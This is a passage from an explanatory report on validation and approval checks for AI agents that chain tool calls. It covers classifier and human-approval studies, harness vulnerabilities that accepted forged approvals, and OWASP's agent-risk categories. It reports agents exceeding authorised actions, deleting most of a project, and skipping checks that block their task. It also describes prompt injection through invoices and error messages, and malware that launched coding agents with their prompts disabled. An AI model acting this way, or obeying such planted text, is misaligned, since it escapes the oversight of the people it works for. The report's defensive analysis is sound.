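The developer can still check individual calls. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, the program pauses when it reaches a tool that the developer's application runs. The application receives the call, which includes a field showing that a program made it, and can validate the arguments before running the tool. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to check arguments and permissions on every such call, and to require approval for high-impact actions regardless of what made the call.

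Anthropic's strict setting makes a call's arguments match the tool's schema, but it isn't supported in this mode, so the application has to check the arguments itself. Developers can also specify whether Claude should call a tool directly or from a program. But Anthropic describes this setting as guiding Claude, so an application that depends on the distinction should also check the field that identifies the caller.

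OpenAI recommends programs for stages with predictable data flow, and direct calls by default for writes and actions that need approval. In the invoice task, a program could read 40 invoices, look up the 40 suppliers and return a table that marks any mismatch. The agent would then propose each payment in a separate direct call for an employee to approve. If the program made the payments too, an employee might authorize all 40 by approving the program once, unless the payment tool required approval for each one.

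Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a way to keep approvals inside the program. By default, the generated code has no direct network access. It must use connectors to reach outside services and never receives the credentials for those services. The runtime intercepts every connector call before it takes effect. If a call needs approval, the runtime stops the program, and the application can show the user the method and its arguments. After approval, the runtime reruns the code from the start, using the recorded results of earlier calls, and then carries out the approved call. If a call differs from the recorded sequence, the run ends with an error, so a program that takes a different path the second time can't use the approval for another action.

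Even with these controls, the data passing between tools may still be wrong. Felendler and colleagues built a test database server and ran four attacks against agents based on two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Several attacks succeeded without any escape from the sandbox. In one, a tool returned the wrong person's pass key. The program used that key in its next query and reported the wrong person's door access. The code looked correct on inspection because the fault was in the key. In another attack, the agent followed text in an error message when it rewrote a program that had failed.

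Felendler and colleagues propose checks at several points. A separate model examines tool descriptions before the agent writes any code, and ordinary software inspects the code before it runs in a sandbox. The separate model then examines results and error messages before the agent receives them. Together, these checks blocked all the demonstrated attacks in every trial, but the researchers did not test them against attackers who knew about the defences. It's also unclear how well the checks would handle wrong values in general. The researchers list the pass-key attack among those that code inspection should stop, even though they describe the code as looking correct. Comparing the key with an independent record of who owns it would address the problem more directly.

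### When may a check be left out?

Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute rules. They regarded a violation as a symptom of potential trouble, and wanted designers to make sure that the trouble was either accounted for or unimportant. Running every check on every call would also make agents slow, and people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. Five criteria help to decide whether a particular check can go:

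- **Reversibility:** Can someone fully undo the action, and would they notice the problem in time?
- **Reach:** How much could the action damage or disclose?
- **Trust in the source:** Who could have written or changed the data?
- **Remaining cover:** Does another check still protect the sink?
- **Authorisation:** Did someone responsible for the risk decide to leave the check out?

| Omitted check | Reversibility | Reach | Trust in the source | Remaining cover | Authorisation | Acceptable? |
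|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each read-only search | Nobody can recall a leaked query | Small without private data | Low | Checks on any later use of the summary | Developer | Yes, without private data |
| Approval for each edit in a sandbox | High, if a copy exists elsewhere | The sandbox | Can be low | Review before the work leaves the sandbox | Developer or user | Yes |
| Second check on data verified upstream | Depends on the sink | Depends on the sink | High, if nothing has changed | A hash comparison at the sink | Developer | In part |
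| New approval where an old one exists | Low for a payment | One payment | Depends on the new request | Content and authority checks | Whoever gave the approval | Only for the identical action |
| Any check, in an emergency | Varies | Often wide | Uncertain | A substitute check | Someone named in advance | Rarely |

An agent that searches public web pages and writes a summary for one person doesn't need approval for each search. This changes if the agent also holds private data, because a search query is an outgoing message. If the agent's employer secretly plans to buy a company, searching for that company's name discloses something to the search provider. AI SDK lists access to private data, along with spending money and running code, among the actions for which approval is useful. If the agent later uses the summary in another task, the harness also needs to record that the text came from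 the open web.

A sandbox can replace individual approvals for edits made inside it. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), a blogger's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that turning off the approval prompts leaves the sandbox in place. In the mode for editing a project, the agent can write only within the working directory, and network access is off by default. But an edited file may later run outside the sandbox, for example when a developer runs the project's build script, so someone has to review it first.

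The edit must also be reversible. A sandbox doesn't help if the working directory contains the only copy of a patent application. An undo feature may also leave some changes in place. Cloudflare's runtime can roll back a run, but it skips any method whose developer wrote no reversal, and it marks the whole run as rolled back if it reversed at least one call.

Data that was valid upstream may have changed by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the harness checks an account number against the supplier's record at 9 a.m. and the payment goes out at 5 p.m. If someone alters the queued payment at noon, the morning's check no longer protects it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025), not the similarly titled paper on forbidden tool calls, introduced a 66-task benchmark for studying such flaws in agents. According to a survey, *The Balkanization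 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined countermeasures in *Mind the Gap* reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12% to 8%.

One of those countermeasures rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting, or checks and acts in a single step. This works only if the model follows the rewritten request. A hash comparison in the harness doesn't depend on the model and takes little compute. Earlier verification can therefore justify skipping a second trial or human review, but the harness should still confirm that the data hasn't changed. The earlier check must also have tested the right thing, since a format check doesn't replace a content check.

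An approval to pay the stationery supplier £480 in March doesn't cover a payment in April. The harness can reasonably reuse it to resend the identical March request after a timeout, provided that the payment tool recognises the repeat and doesn't pay twice. OpenAI recommends making tools idempotent in this way where possible. Cloudflare's runtime prevents an old approval from restarting a run that has finished or that a user has rejected. For regular payments, the company could instead grant a broader approval, such as up to £500 a month to one account until December. A person would then have chosen those limits, whereas reusing the March approval for later payments would go beyond what the approver intended.

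Emergencies are the hardest case. Suppose the supplier database is down, and a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the company pays today. A bank transfer can be difficult to recover, so the payment should wait unless an employee can do the missing check another way, such as by phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract. Skipping a check makes more sense when the action is easy to reverse and delay would be harmful. For example, an agent may need to disconnect a server that is leaking data when the person on call doesn't answer. Even then, someone responsible should have authorized this in advance.

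The agent should never declare an emergency itself, and it should not trust a message that claims there is one, because forged invoices are often marked urgent. An override should cover one action, expire soon afterwards and leave a log entry for someone else to review. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which brings in human judgment and discourages abuse. Snowflake's agent has a similar check. Even in the mode that bypasses approvals, it still prompts the user for a few high-risk tools.

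## How do validation steps come to be bypassed?

Someone can switch off any of the checks in the rebuilt patch chain, and the agent will then make the same calls without them. The remedy depends on who switched them off. For example, training employees to read approval prompts won't stop malware from starting an agent with its prompts disabled.

The table sorts the main cases by who or what removes the check. Only some count as explicit bypasses.

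| Who or what | Typical case | Explicit bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| User or operator | Starts the agent in a mode without approval prompts | Yes |
| User or operator | Approves a prompt without reading it | No, the check ran and failed |
| Developer | Passes one tool's raw output straight to the next | Only if the developer removed an existing check |
| Author of a document or tool description | Writes that a check is unnecessary or already done | Yes, if the agent then skips the check |
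| Agent | Avoids a check that blocks its task | Yes |
| Harness | Accepts a call or approval without proof of where it came from | No, the check was missing or failed |
| Malware | Starts an installed agent with its prompts disabled | Yes |

### Users who turn off approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers instead use a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off all the prompts. Anthropic advises against using it outside isolated environments. Other coding agents have similar settings, often called "YOLO mode".

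Users can also remove prompts one kind at a time by saving a rule that lets matching commands run without approval. Such a rule can be much broader than it looks. If a user allows every command that starts Python, the agent can run any Python script, including one that deletes or uploads files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands in June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The post also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

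Starting a session in bypass mode is an explicit bypass. An allow-rule for Python is less clear-cut, because the user chose to skip some prompts but may not have realised how many. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents request permission, warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the system trusts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 80 of them, the misuse happened partly because the user had let actions run without review. For example, one user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports can't establish how often bypassing review leads to harm, because people rarely write about sessions where nothing went wrong.

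### How well do people check when the prompts are on?

Turning off permission prompts reduces safety very little if nobody was reading them. According to Anthropic's August post, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of these prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan is also more likely to need changes than a routine command.

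Anthropic tested attention more directly in a controlled coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

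The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automatic classifier replaces most approval prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

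Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The post doesn't include the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each command was dangerous by itself, so the study doesn't measure how well people or the classifier would detect an unsafe chain whose last call looks ordinary.

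An independent study found that people did much better under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

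- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones.
- In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. This group blocked 53.9%.
- A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%.

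These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because an unwanted lounge pass is a different kind of problem from a dangerous command. The conditions favoured careful review, since each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and the study took about 11 minutes. Even so, people who reviewed every action allowed two in five of the unrequested ones.

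Yan's third group also gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts automatically lead to better decisions. Its members saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because an action reached someone in the third group only if that person had chosen "ask" for its category. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the assignment was not fully random. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions.

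Some professional developers who review an agent's code carefully still sometimes approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an action may leave no trace in the code. In the patch chain, a developer could read every changed line and still not discover that the agent had also uploaded a confidential file. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the 61% is not an estimate for all developers.

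### What the automatic classifier catches and misses

Auto mode has since become the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For many users, the classifier is therefore the main check on what the agent does.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports an evaluation from March 2026, describes which actions a classifier checks. Reading files, searching and editing inside the project don't go through the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage uses reasoning to make the final decision.

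| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real cases, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

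In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to, so the authority check failed rather than being bypassed. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action. It also says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

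The classifier can recognise some unsafe chains because it receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script's contents. But it doesn't receive tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that planted instructions and persuasive excuses from the agent couldn't influence the decision.

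As a result, the classifier often can't check where a value came from. In the invoice task, its input showed that the agent had called `read_invoice` and `find_supplier`, but not which of them had returned the account number. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection.

Anthropic's August post also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the controlled study only weakly, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the severity of the harm.

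The post also includes prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even in bypass mode without additional safeguards, so these tests could show at most a small benefit from the classifier.

### Negligence or a predictable result?

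Users who turn off the prompts are arguably to blame, much as a finance employee would be for disabling a payment control because it was slow. The setting has "dangerously" in its name, Anthropic warns against using it on an ordinary machine, and users can choose narrower rules or a sandbox instead.

Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the explanation either. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, not because awareness makes people careless. Still, the finding suggests that another warning would not help much.

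The opposing argument is that prompt design makes bypass predictable. If a quarter of sessions start without prompts, individual carelessness does not fully explain bypass. Zhong and colleagues report that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study also suggests that people who keep the prompts on get less protection from them as the session continues.

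Many prompts also lack the information users need to decide well. Zhong and colleagues identified uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* similarly criticizes existing products because most of their approval prompts show a raw command on one line, while file edits and plans get richer previews. This may partly explain why users reject so many more plans than commands.

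The recommended alternatives can create the same pressure. Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work such as running tests or building a project. Harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely.

The evidence better supports the second explanation for why bypass is so common, although some of it comes from a company that sells an alternative to manual approval. That explanation doesn't excuse every decision to bypass. Someone who disables the prompts on a machine with access to live customer data takes a much greater risk than someone who does so in an empty sandbox, and can reasonably be expected to know that.

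A company should not rely on a check that interrupts people hundreds of times a day. It can reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences and restrict who can turn off the approval requirement. It also shouldn't let the harness treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends against this because repeated approval may only reflect fatigue. If the harness turned 20 hurried clicks into a permanent rule, it would remove a check that people had already stopped applying carefully.

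### Developers who pass raw output along

A developer may connect one tool's output directly to another tool because a check would add delay or take time to write. In the invoice task, this would mean sending the account number from `read_invoice` to `schedule_payment` without comparing it with the supplier's record.

Usually the check was never written. If the company had a comparison and the developer removed it to make payments faster, that would be an explicit bypass. The running system would behave the same way in both cases, so an investigator would need the code's history to tell them apart.

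Developers may also assume that the receiving tool will reject bad input. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides a function that lets an agent install software packages by name. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed that this function checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden input, so some dangerous names got through. (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded security flaws.) Developers who passed package names straight from the model to the function had no second check to catch them.

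In another bulletin on the function, AWS advises developers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to it. If an application must accept package names from such sources, it should validate them against strict naming rules first. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden inputs, because valid package names have a narrow format. The bulletins don't establish how many developers forwarded raw names, or whether they did so for speed.

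### Text that tells the agent to skip a check

Someone who can't change the harness may still be able to write text the agent reads. They might write in a project file, web page or tool description that approval is unnecessary or has already been given.

The effect of planted text depends on where the check is. If the only protection is an instruction to the model, such as "ask me before paying", the text can lead the model to disregard it. Such instructions are unreliable even without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, for example because the harness had condensed a long session.

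Text alone can't turn off a check that the harness performs, but it might lead the agent to use a tool that the check doesn't cover, which would be an explicit bypass. The text might also supply a false claim of approval, and if the check accepts that claim, the check has run but failed.

Zhong and colleagues identified prompt injection in 21 of the 290 reports, compared with 130 in which the model simply took a wrong action. Prompt injection may be underrepresented, however, because a victim is more likely to notice a deleted project than a secretly copied password.

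Tool descriptions need particular care because some checks depend on them. Yan built a system that reads each MCP tool's name, description and input schema, then decides which of the user's rules apply. The server's developer writes all three, and no central authority verifies that they are complete or true. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not deliberately misleading ones, and the system still failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Yan concluded that the system was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

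An agent can also skip a check without any such text, simply because the check prevents it from completing its task.

### Harnesses that fail to enforce their own checks

A harness's checks can be missing or fail even when the user leaves every protection on. Zhong and colleagues found that the harness's protections failed in 147 of their 290 reports. In 77 of these, rules for the harness's own file tools did not apply to shell commands, which could read or change the same files. In 52, a filter examined the text of a command and not its effect. A rule against one deletion command, for example, does not cover the many other ways to delete a file.

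In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a related group of flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the harness in the affected products could accept what looked like a model's tool call or a person's approval without verifying that it was genuine. Google and Vercel released their fixes in July, and AWS says the affected versions of its service predate 31 July.

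| Product | What the harness failed to verify | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore (CVE-2026-18830) | That the model, and not the caller, had written the tool call | Rejects tool calls that a caller supplies in the final message |
| Google Agent Development Kit (CVE-2026-18236) | That an approval was for a tool the agent had, a tool that needed approval, and the original call | Checks all three |
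| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode (CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651) | That a request from the sandbox matched a call the model had made | Requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact tool and input |

In the AWS case, the missing step was an origin check. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that an authenticated user could run tools without involving the model, bypassing the security controls that depended on it. Instructions to the model and filters on its output would not have prevented this. The user could run only the tools configured for that harness, so the possible damage varied from one customer to another.

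The approval step in Google's product accepted forged approvals. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. To exploit it, an attacker first needed a way to alter the agent's session history. Google also fixed a separate flaw that could cause an optional feature for resuming interrupted tasks to treat a tool call in a user's message as if the model had made it.

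Vercel's harness checked which program a request appeared to come from, but not whether the model had made a matching call. To exploit this, an attacker needed untrusted code already running in the sandbox, such as a malicious software dependency. The fix ties each permission to one exact call, as Zhang and colleagues' approvals do. According to NVD, the US vulnerability database, users can also reduce the risk by giving the agent only non-sensitive tools when it works with untrusted code.

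AWS left a similar issue for developers to handle in Strands, its open-source agent library. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, Strands can run the tool without calling the model. The Hacker News confirmed that this shortcut was still in the code on 5 August. In April, someone had proposed removing it, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS instead told developers in new documentation to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can shape. An application that forwards a caller's messages unchanged may be exposed to this issue, unlike one that follows the advice.

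A harness can also enforce a rule on one part of a call but leave another part unchecked. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a Strands tool for making web requests. Operators could specify which sites were allowed to receive a credential, but the tool also let the model control a network setting that could undermine this restriction, so even a correct list of approved sites could fail to protect the credential.

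The public records don't establish whether anyone used the flaws that Ingber and Ivgi presented against a live system before the fixes.

### Malware that starts the agent itself

The August 2025 compromise of Nx, a tool for building software with 4.6 million weekly downloads at the time, involved failures in two places. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, that attackers used a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal a token for publishing new versions. They then published malicious versions for about four hours.

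Nx lacked control over who could publish its packages. Xebia, a technology consultancy, notes that the publishing token could be accessed without explicit approval. The Nx team has since required two-factor authentication, stopped accepting publishing tokens and introduced manual approval for every release. Its packages now use short-lived credentials tied to an authorised workflow, according to Socket, a software security company. A stolen long-lived token would therefore no longer be enough to publish a malicious version.

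The other failure happened on the computers of people who installed those versions. The malware looked for AI coding tools, started them with their permission prompts disabled, and used them to search for files that might contain secrets. This was an explicit bypass, since the attacker used the vendors' own settings to turn off the prompts without the computer owner's approval. Wiz, a cloud security company, observed the technique succeed in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' other safeguards sometimes intervened.

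The disabled approval prompts were not the main cause of the damage. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) explains that the malware collected several kinds of credentials itself. It used the AI tools mainly to list interesting files, then read and uploaded those files with its own code. Stolen data ended up in public repositories on more than 1,000 victims' accounts. Even if the AI tools had refused to start without approval, the malware could still have searched the disk by conventional means, because it was already running with the user's permissions.

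## What does OWASP's category ASI02 cover?

ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, is the second entry in OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for AI agents and the one closest to unsafe composition. OWASP is short for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a volunteer community with a nonprofit foundation behind it, and its security guidance is free to use. Its Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Security teams investigating a harmful chain can use OWASP's categories to name what happened and compare it with other cases. However, some unsafe chains fall under entries other than ASI02, which also includes harms that involve only one call.

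### How OWASP made the list

OWASP already had a Top 10 for applications built on language models, with an entry on excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they and their fellow contributors wanted to go deeper into agent security. OWASP released the new list in December 2025, after more than a year of research and review with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers (OWASP, 2025). An expert review board also evaluated the list, with members from public bodies and research institutes, such as NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, and from companies including Microsoft, AWS, Cisco and Oracle.

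The list is therefore a summary of expert opinion. OWASP calls the ten entries the most critical risks facing agents, but its announcement describes no method for scoring or ranking them, so ASI02's second place doesn't mean that tool misuse is the second most common or second most expensive cause of harm. A company should rank the risks by what its own agents can do. For example, there is much more scope for tool misuse with an agent that makes payments than with one that only summarises public web pages.

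Some of the experts also have a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft, whose staff sat on the review board, uses the list to present the security controls in its agent products. This is another reason not to treat the ranking as a measurement, though it doesn't make the risks less real.

In late November 2026, OWASP's page for the list still offered the December 2025 edition.

### What the entry says about chaining and validation

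ASI02 covers cases where an agent has legitimate tools and permission to use them, but uses them in a harmful way. In *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, Velida applies the entry to an agent he built. He lists causes including prompt injection, ambiguous instructions, unsafe delegation and misalignment (the model pursuing something its user or developer didn't intend). The agent might delete valuable data, send private data out or call an expensive service far too often.

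The description lists chaining as one way misuse can happen. The last of the eight mitigations, as quoted by Velida, is for developers to monitor for "unusual tool-chaining patterns (e.g., DB read followed by external transfer)", where DB stands for database.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives chaining more prominence. It describes legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". In its example, a tool accepts plain-language requests to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the company. It has permission for both the deletion and the email.

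An early draft of the entry, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md* (M and Goodman), had a separate example of this kind of chain, called "Tool Chaining (Policy Bypass)", in which an agent reads a database, exports the result to a spreadsheet file and emails it to an outside address. A reviewer thought the example belonged under ASI03, the entry on identity and privilege, and its removal was agreed in the reply. The published advice on monitoring still uses nearly the same sequence. Although the draft labelled the example a policy bypass, nobody in it switches off a check, because the company has no rule about combining these steps.

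The entry is more specific about validating tool inputs than tool outputs. Velida quotes its advice that developers treat the model's output as untrusted and validate the intent and arguments of each call before it runs. The description includes manipulated tool output among the harms, but none of the eight mitigations he quotes requires checking a tool's result before the model receives it.

### Where the neighbouring entries begin

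One incident can match several OWASP entries because some describe how an incident started, while others describe what the agent did or how far the harm spread. The table gives a question for distinguishing ASI02 from each entry it overlaps with. The last two entries in the table come from OWASP's list for language-model applications.

| Entry | What it covers | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Planted text redirects the agent's goals or plans | Did the agent start pursuing someone else's aim? |
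| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent uses inherited or stolen authority | Did it act beyond its own permissions? |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Someone has compromised a third-party tool or component | Was the tool itself malicious or altered? |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Did untrusted text run as code? |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads across agents and systems | Did other agents or systems pass the harm on? |
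| Excessive Agency | The model has more power than its task needs | Is the problem what the agent could do, or what it did? |
| Improper Output Handling | The application passes on the model's output without adequate validation | Would checking that one handover have been enough? |

The boundary with ASI03 is hardest to draw when one agent asks another to act. In the discussion of the draft by M and Goodman, the case is an identity problem if the first agent used a fake token or a false identity, and tool misuse if it merely persuaded the second agent to do something that agent was already allowed to do. The discussion treats identity as the primary cause when a false identity made the misuse possible.

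The draft places poisoned, impersonated or malicious tools in ASI04, not ASI02. *Tool Misuse*, a glossary entry from the security firm Zealynx, also distinguishes between whether a tool came from a trustworthy source and whether the agent uses a legitimate tool safely. Classification is looser in practice. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an invoice agent through the poisoned description of a third-party MCP tool, and assigns it to both entries. This is reasonable because the agent also had access to the company's supplier records and email, so the compromised tool could lead it to do damage with tools that nobody had tampered with.

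Two of the four harmful patterns described earlier fit better under other entries. The agent that downloads and runs a stranger's patch belongs under ASI05, where Sotiropoulos gives a similar example involving Auto-GPT, an early AI agent. The forged approval that an agent saves and later trusts belongs under ASI06, memory and context poisoning. If the agent then persuades a person to approve the payment, ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, also applies. A company that searched its incident records only for ASI02 would miss both patterns.

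Excessive Agency means that an agent has too much power, whereas ASI02 covers what an agent does with its tools. MITRE's *CWE-250*, a catalogue entry for software that runs with more privilege than it needs, lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term. An agent can have too much power without misusing it, and it can also misuse tools it needs, as when the invoice agent pays a fraudster. Removing unnecessary permissions would fix Excessive Agency but wouldn't prevent that payment.

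Improper Output Handling concerns only the handover from the model to whatever uses its output. The AWS function that accepted dangerous package names is a good example, because strict validation of the name would have solved the problem, though such validation wouldn't catch a forged account number.

References to the language-model list need a year as well as a number, because the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. In the 2025 edition, LLM08 referred to weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search documents. In the 2026 edition, it refers to Hidden Context Exposure, according to Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company. Excessive Agency was LLM06 in the 2025 edition, and Improper Output Handling was LLM05.

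### Four borderline cases

These cases are invented, and all involve the invoice agent.

Suppose a bank's confirmation times out, and an agent sends the same £480 payment three times. There is no attacker, and the agent has permission to make each payment. This falls under ASI02. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's guide, describes a similar problem called loop amplification, in which an agent repeats a call without a limit. If a second agent then noticed the low bank balance and cancelled the week's orders, the cancellations would fall under ASI08, because the fault would have spread to another system.

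Suppose the agent is allowed to pay up to £1,000 without approval. One tool's result includes a finance manager's access token, and the agent uses it to pay a genuine invoice for £20,000. The supplier and amount are correct, so the company may lose nothing. The case still belongs under ASI03, because the agent used authority that nobody had given it. Keeping credentials out of tool results would help prevent this, but a better check on the account number wouldn't.

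Suppose an agent saves an email attachment in a shared folder, then runs every script in that folder as part of its month-end routine. The attachment turns out to be a script from an outsider. Each step is permitted, so this is an unsafe composition in the sense used here, but it fits best under OWASP's ASI05 because untrusted text ran as code. Classifying it there also points the company to the more useful fix, which is to stop running files merely because they are in the folder.

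An invoice contains a hidden instruction to collect the company's supplier list and email it to a stranger. The agent abandons the payment and follows the instruction, using its ordinary lookup and email tools. This fits both ASI01 and ASI02, because an outsider changed the agent's goal and the agent then used legitimate tools to pursue the new one. Sotiropoulos puts a similar email case under ASI01 alone. Recording both is more informative, because the company needs to keep invoice text from steering the agent and also restrict where supplier records may go. If the invoice had contained only a false account number, the agent would still have been pursuing its assigned goal, and ASI02 alone would fit better.

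### Which checks the mitigations provide

The next table compares the eight mitigations, as Velida quotes them, with the five kinds of validation step: format, content, origin, authority and human approval. The examples apply each mitigation to the invoice task.

| Mitigation | Validation step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for each tool | Authority | The invoice reader can't delete or send anything |
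| Authentication and approval of actions | Authority, human approval | A person confirms a payment after seeing a preview |
| Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections | Authority | The agent can contact only approved addresses |
| A policy check before each call | Format, content, authority | The harness rejects a malformed or implausible payment |
| Usage budgets | Authority | The agent stops after a set number of calls |
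| Temporary credentials | Authority | The payment token expires after use |
| Validation of tool names and the meaning of calls | Content | The harness rejects a tool with a misleadingly similar name |
| Logging and monitoring | None, unless an alert stops the chain | An alert reports a supplier lookup followed by an outside email |

Most of these are authority checks, which can't distinguish a permitted payment to the real supplier from the same payment to a fraudster. The main gap is that no mitigation requires the harness to record where a value came from, although the advice on tool names helps to establish which tool the agent is calling. The forged account number would get through unless the policy check compared it with the supplier's record or a person noticed it in the preview.

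The advice on chains also takes effect late. Monitoring can reveal that an agent read a database and then sent something outside, but by then the data may already have left. Usage budgets apply across several calls, so they could stop the ten small transfers that together exceeded a limit. But because they count only calls, cost or tokens, they may miss a leak that needs just two cheap calls.

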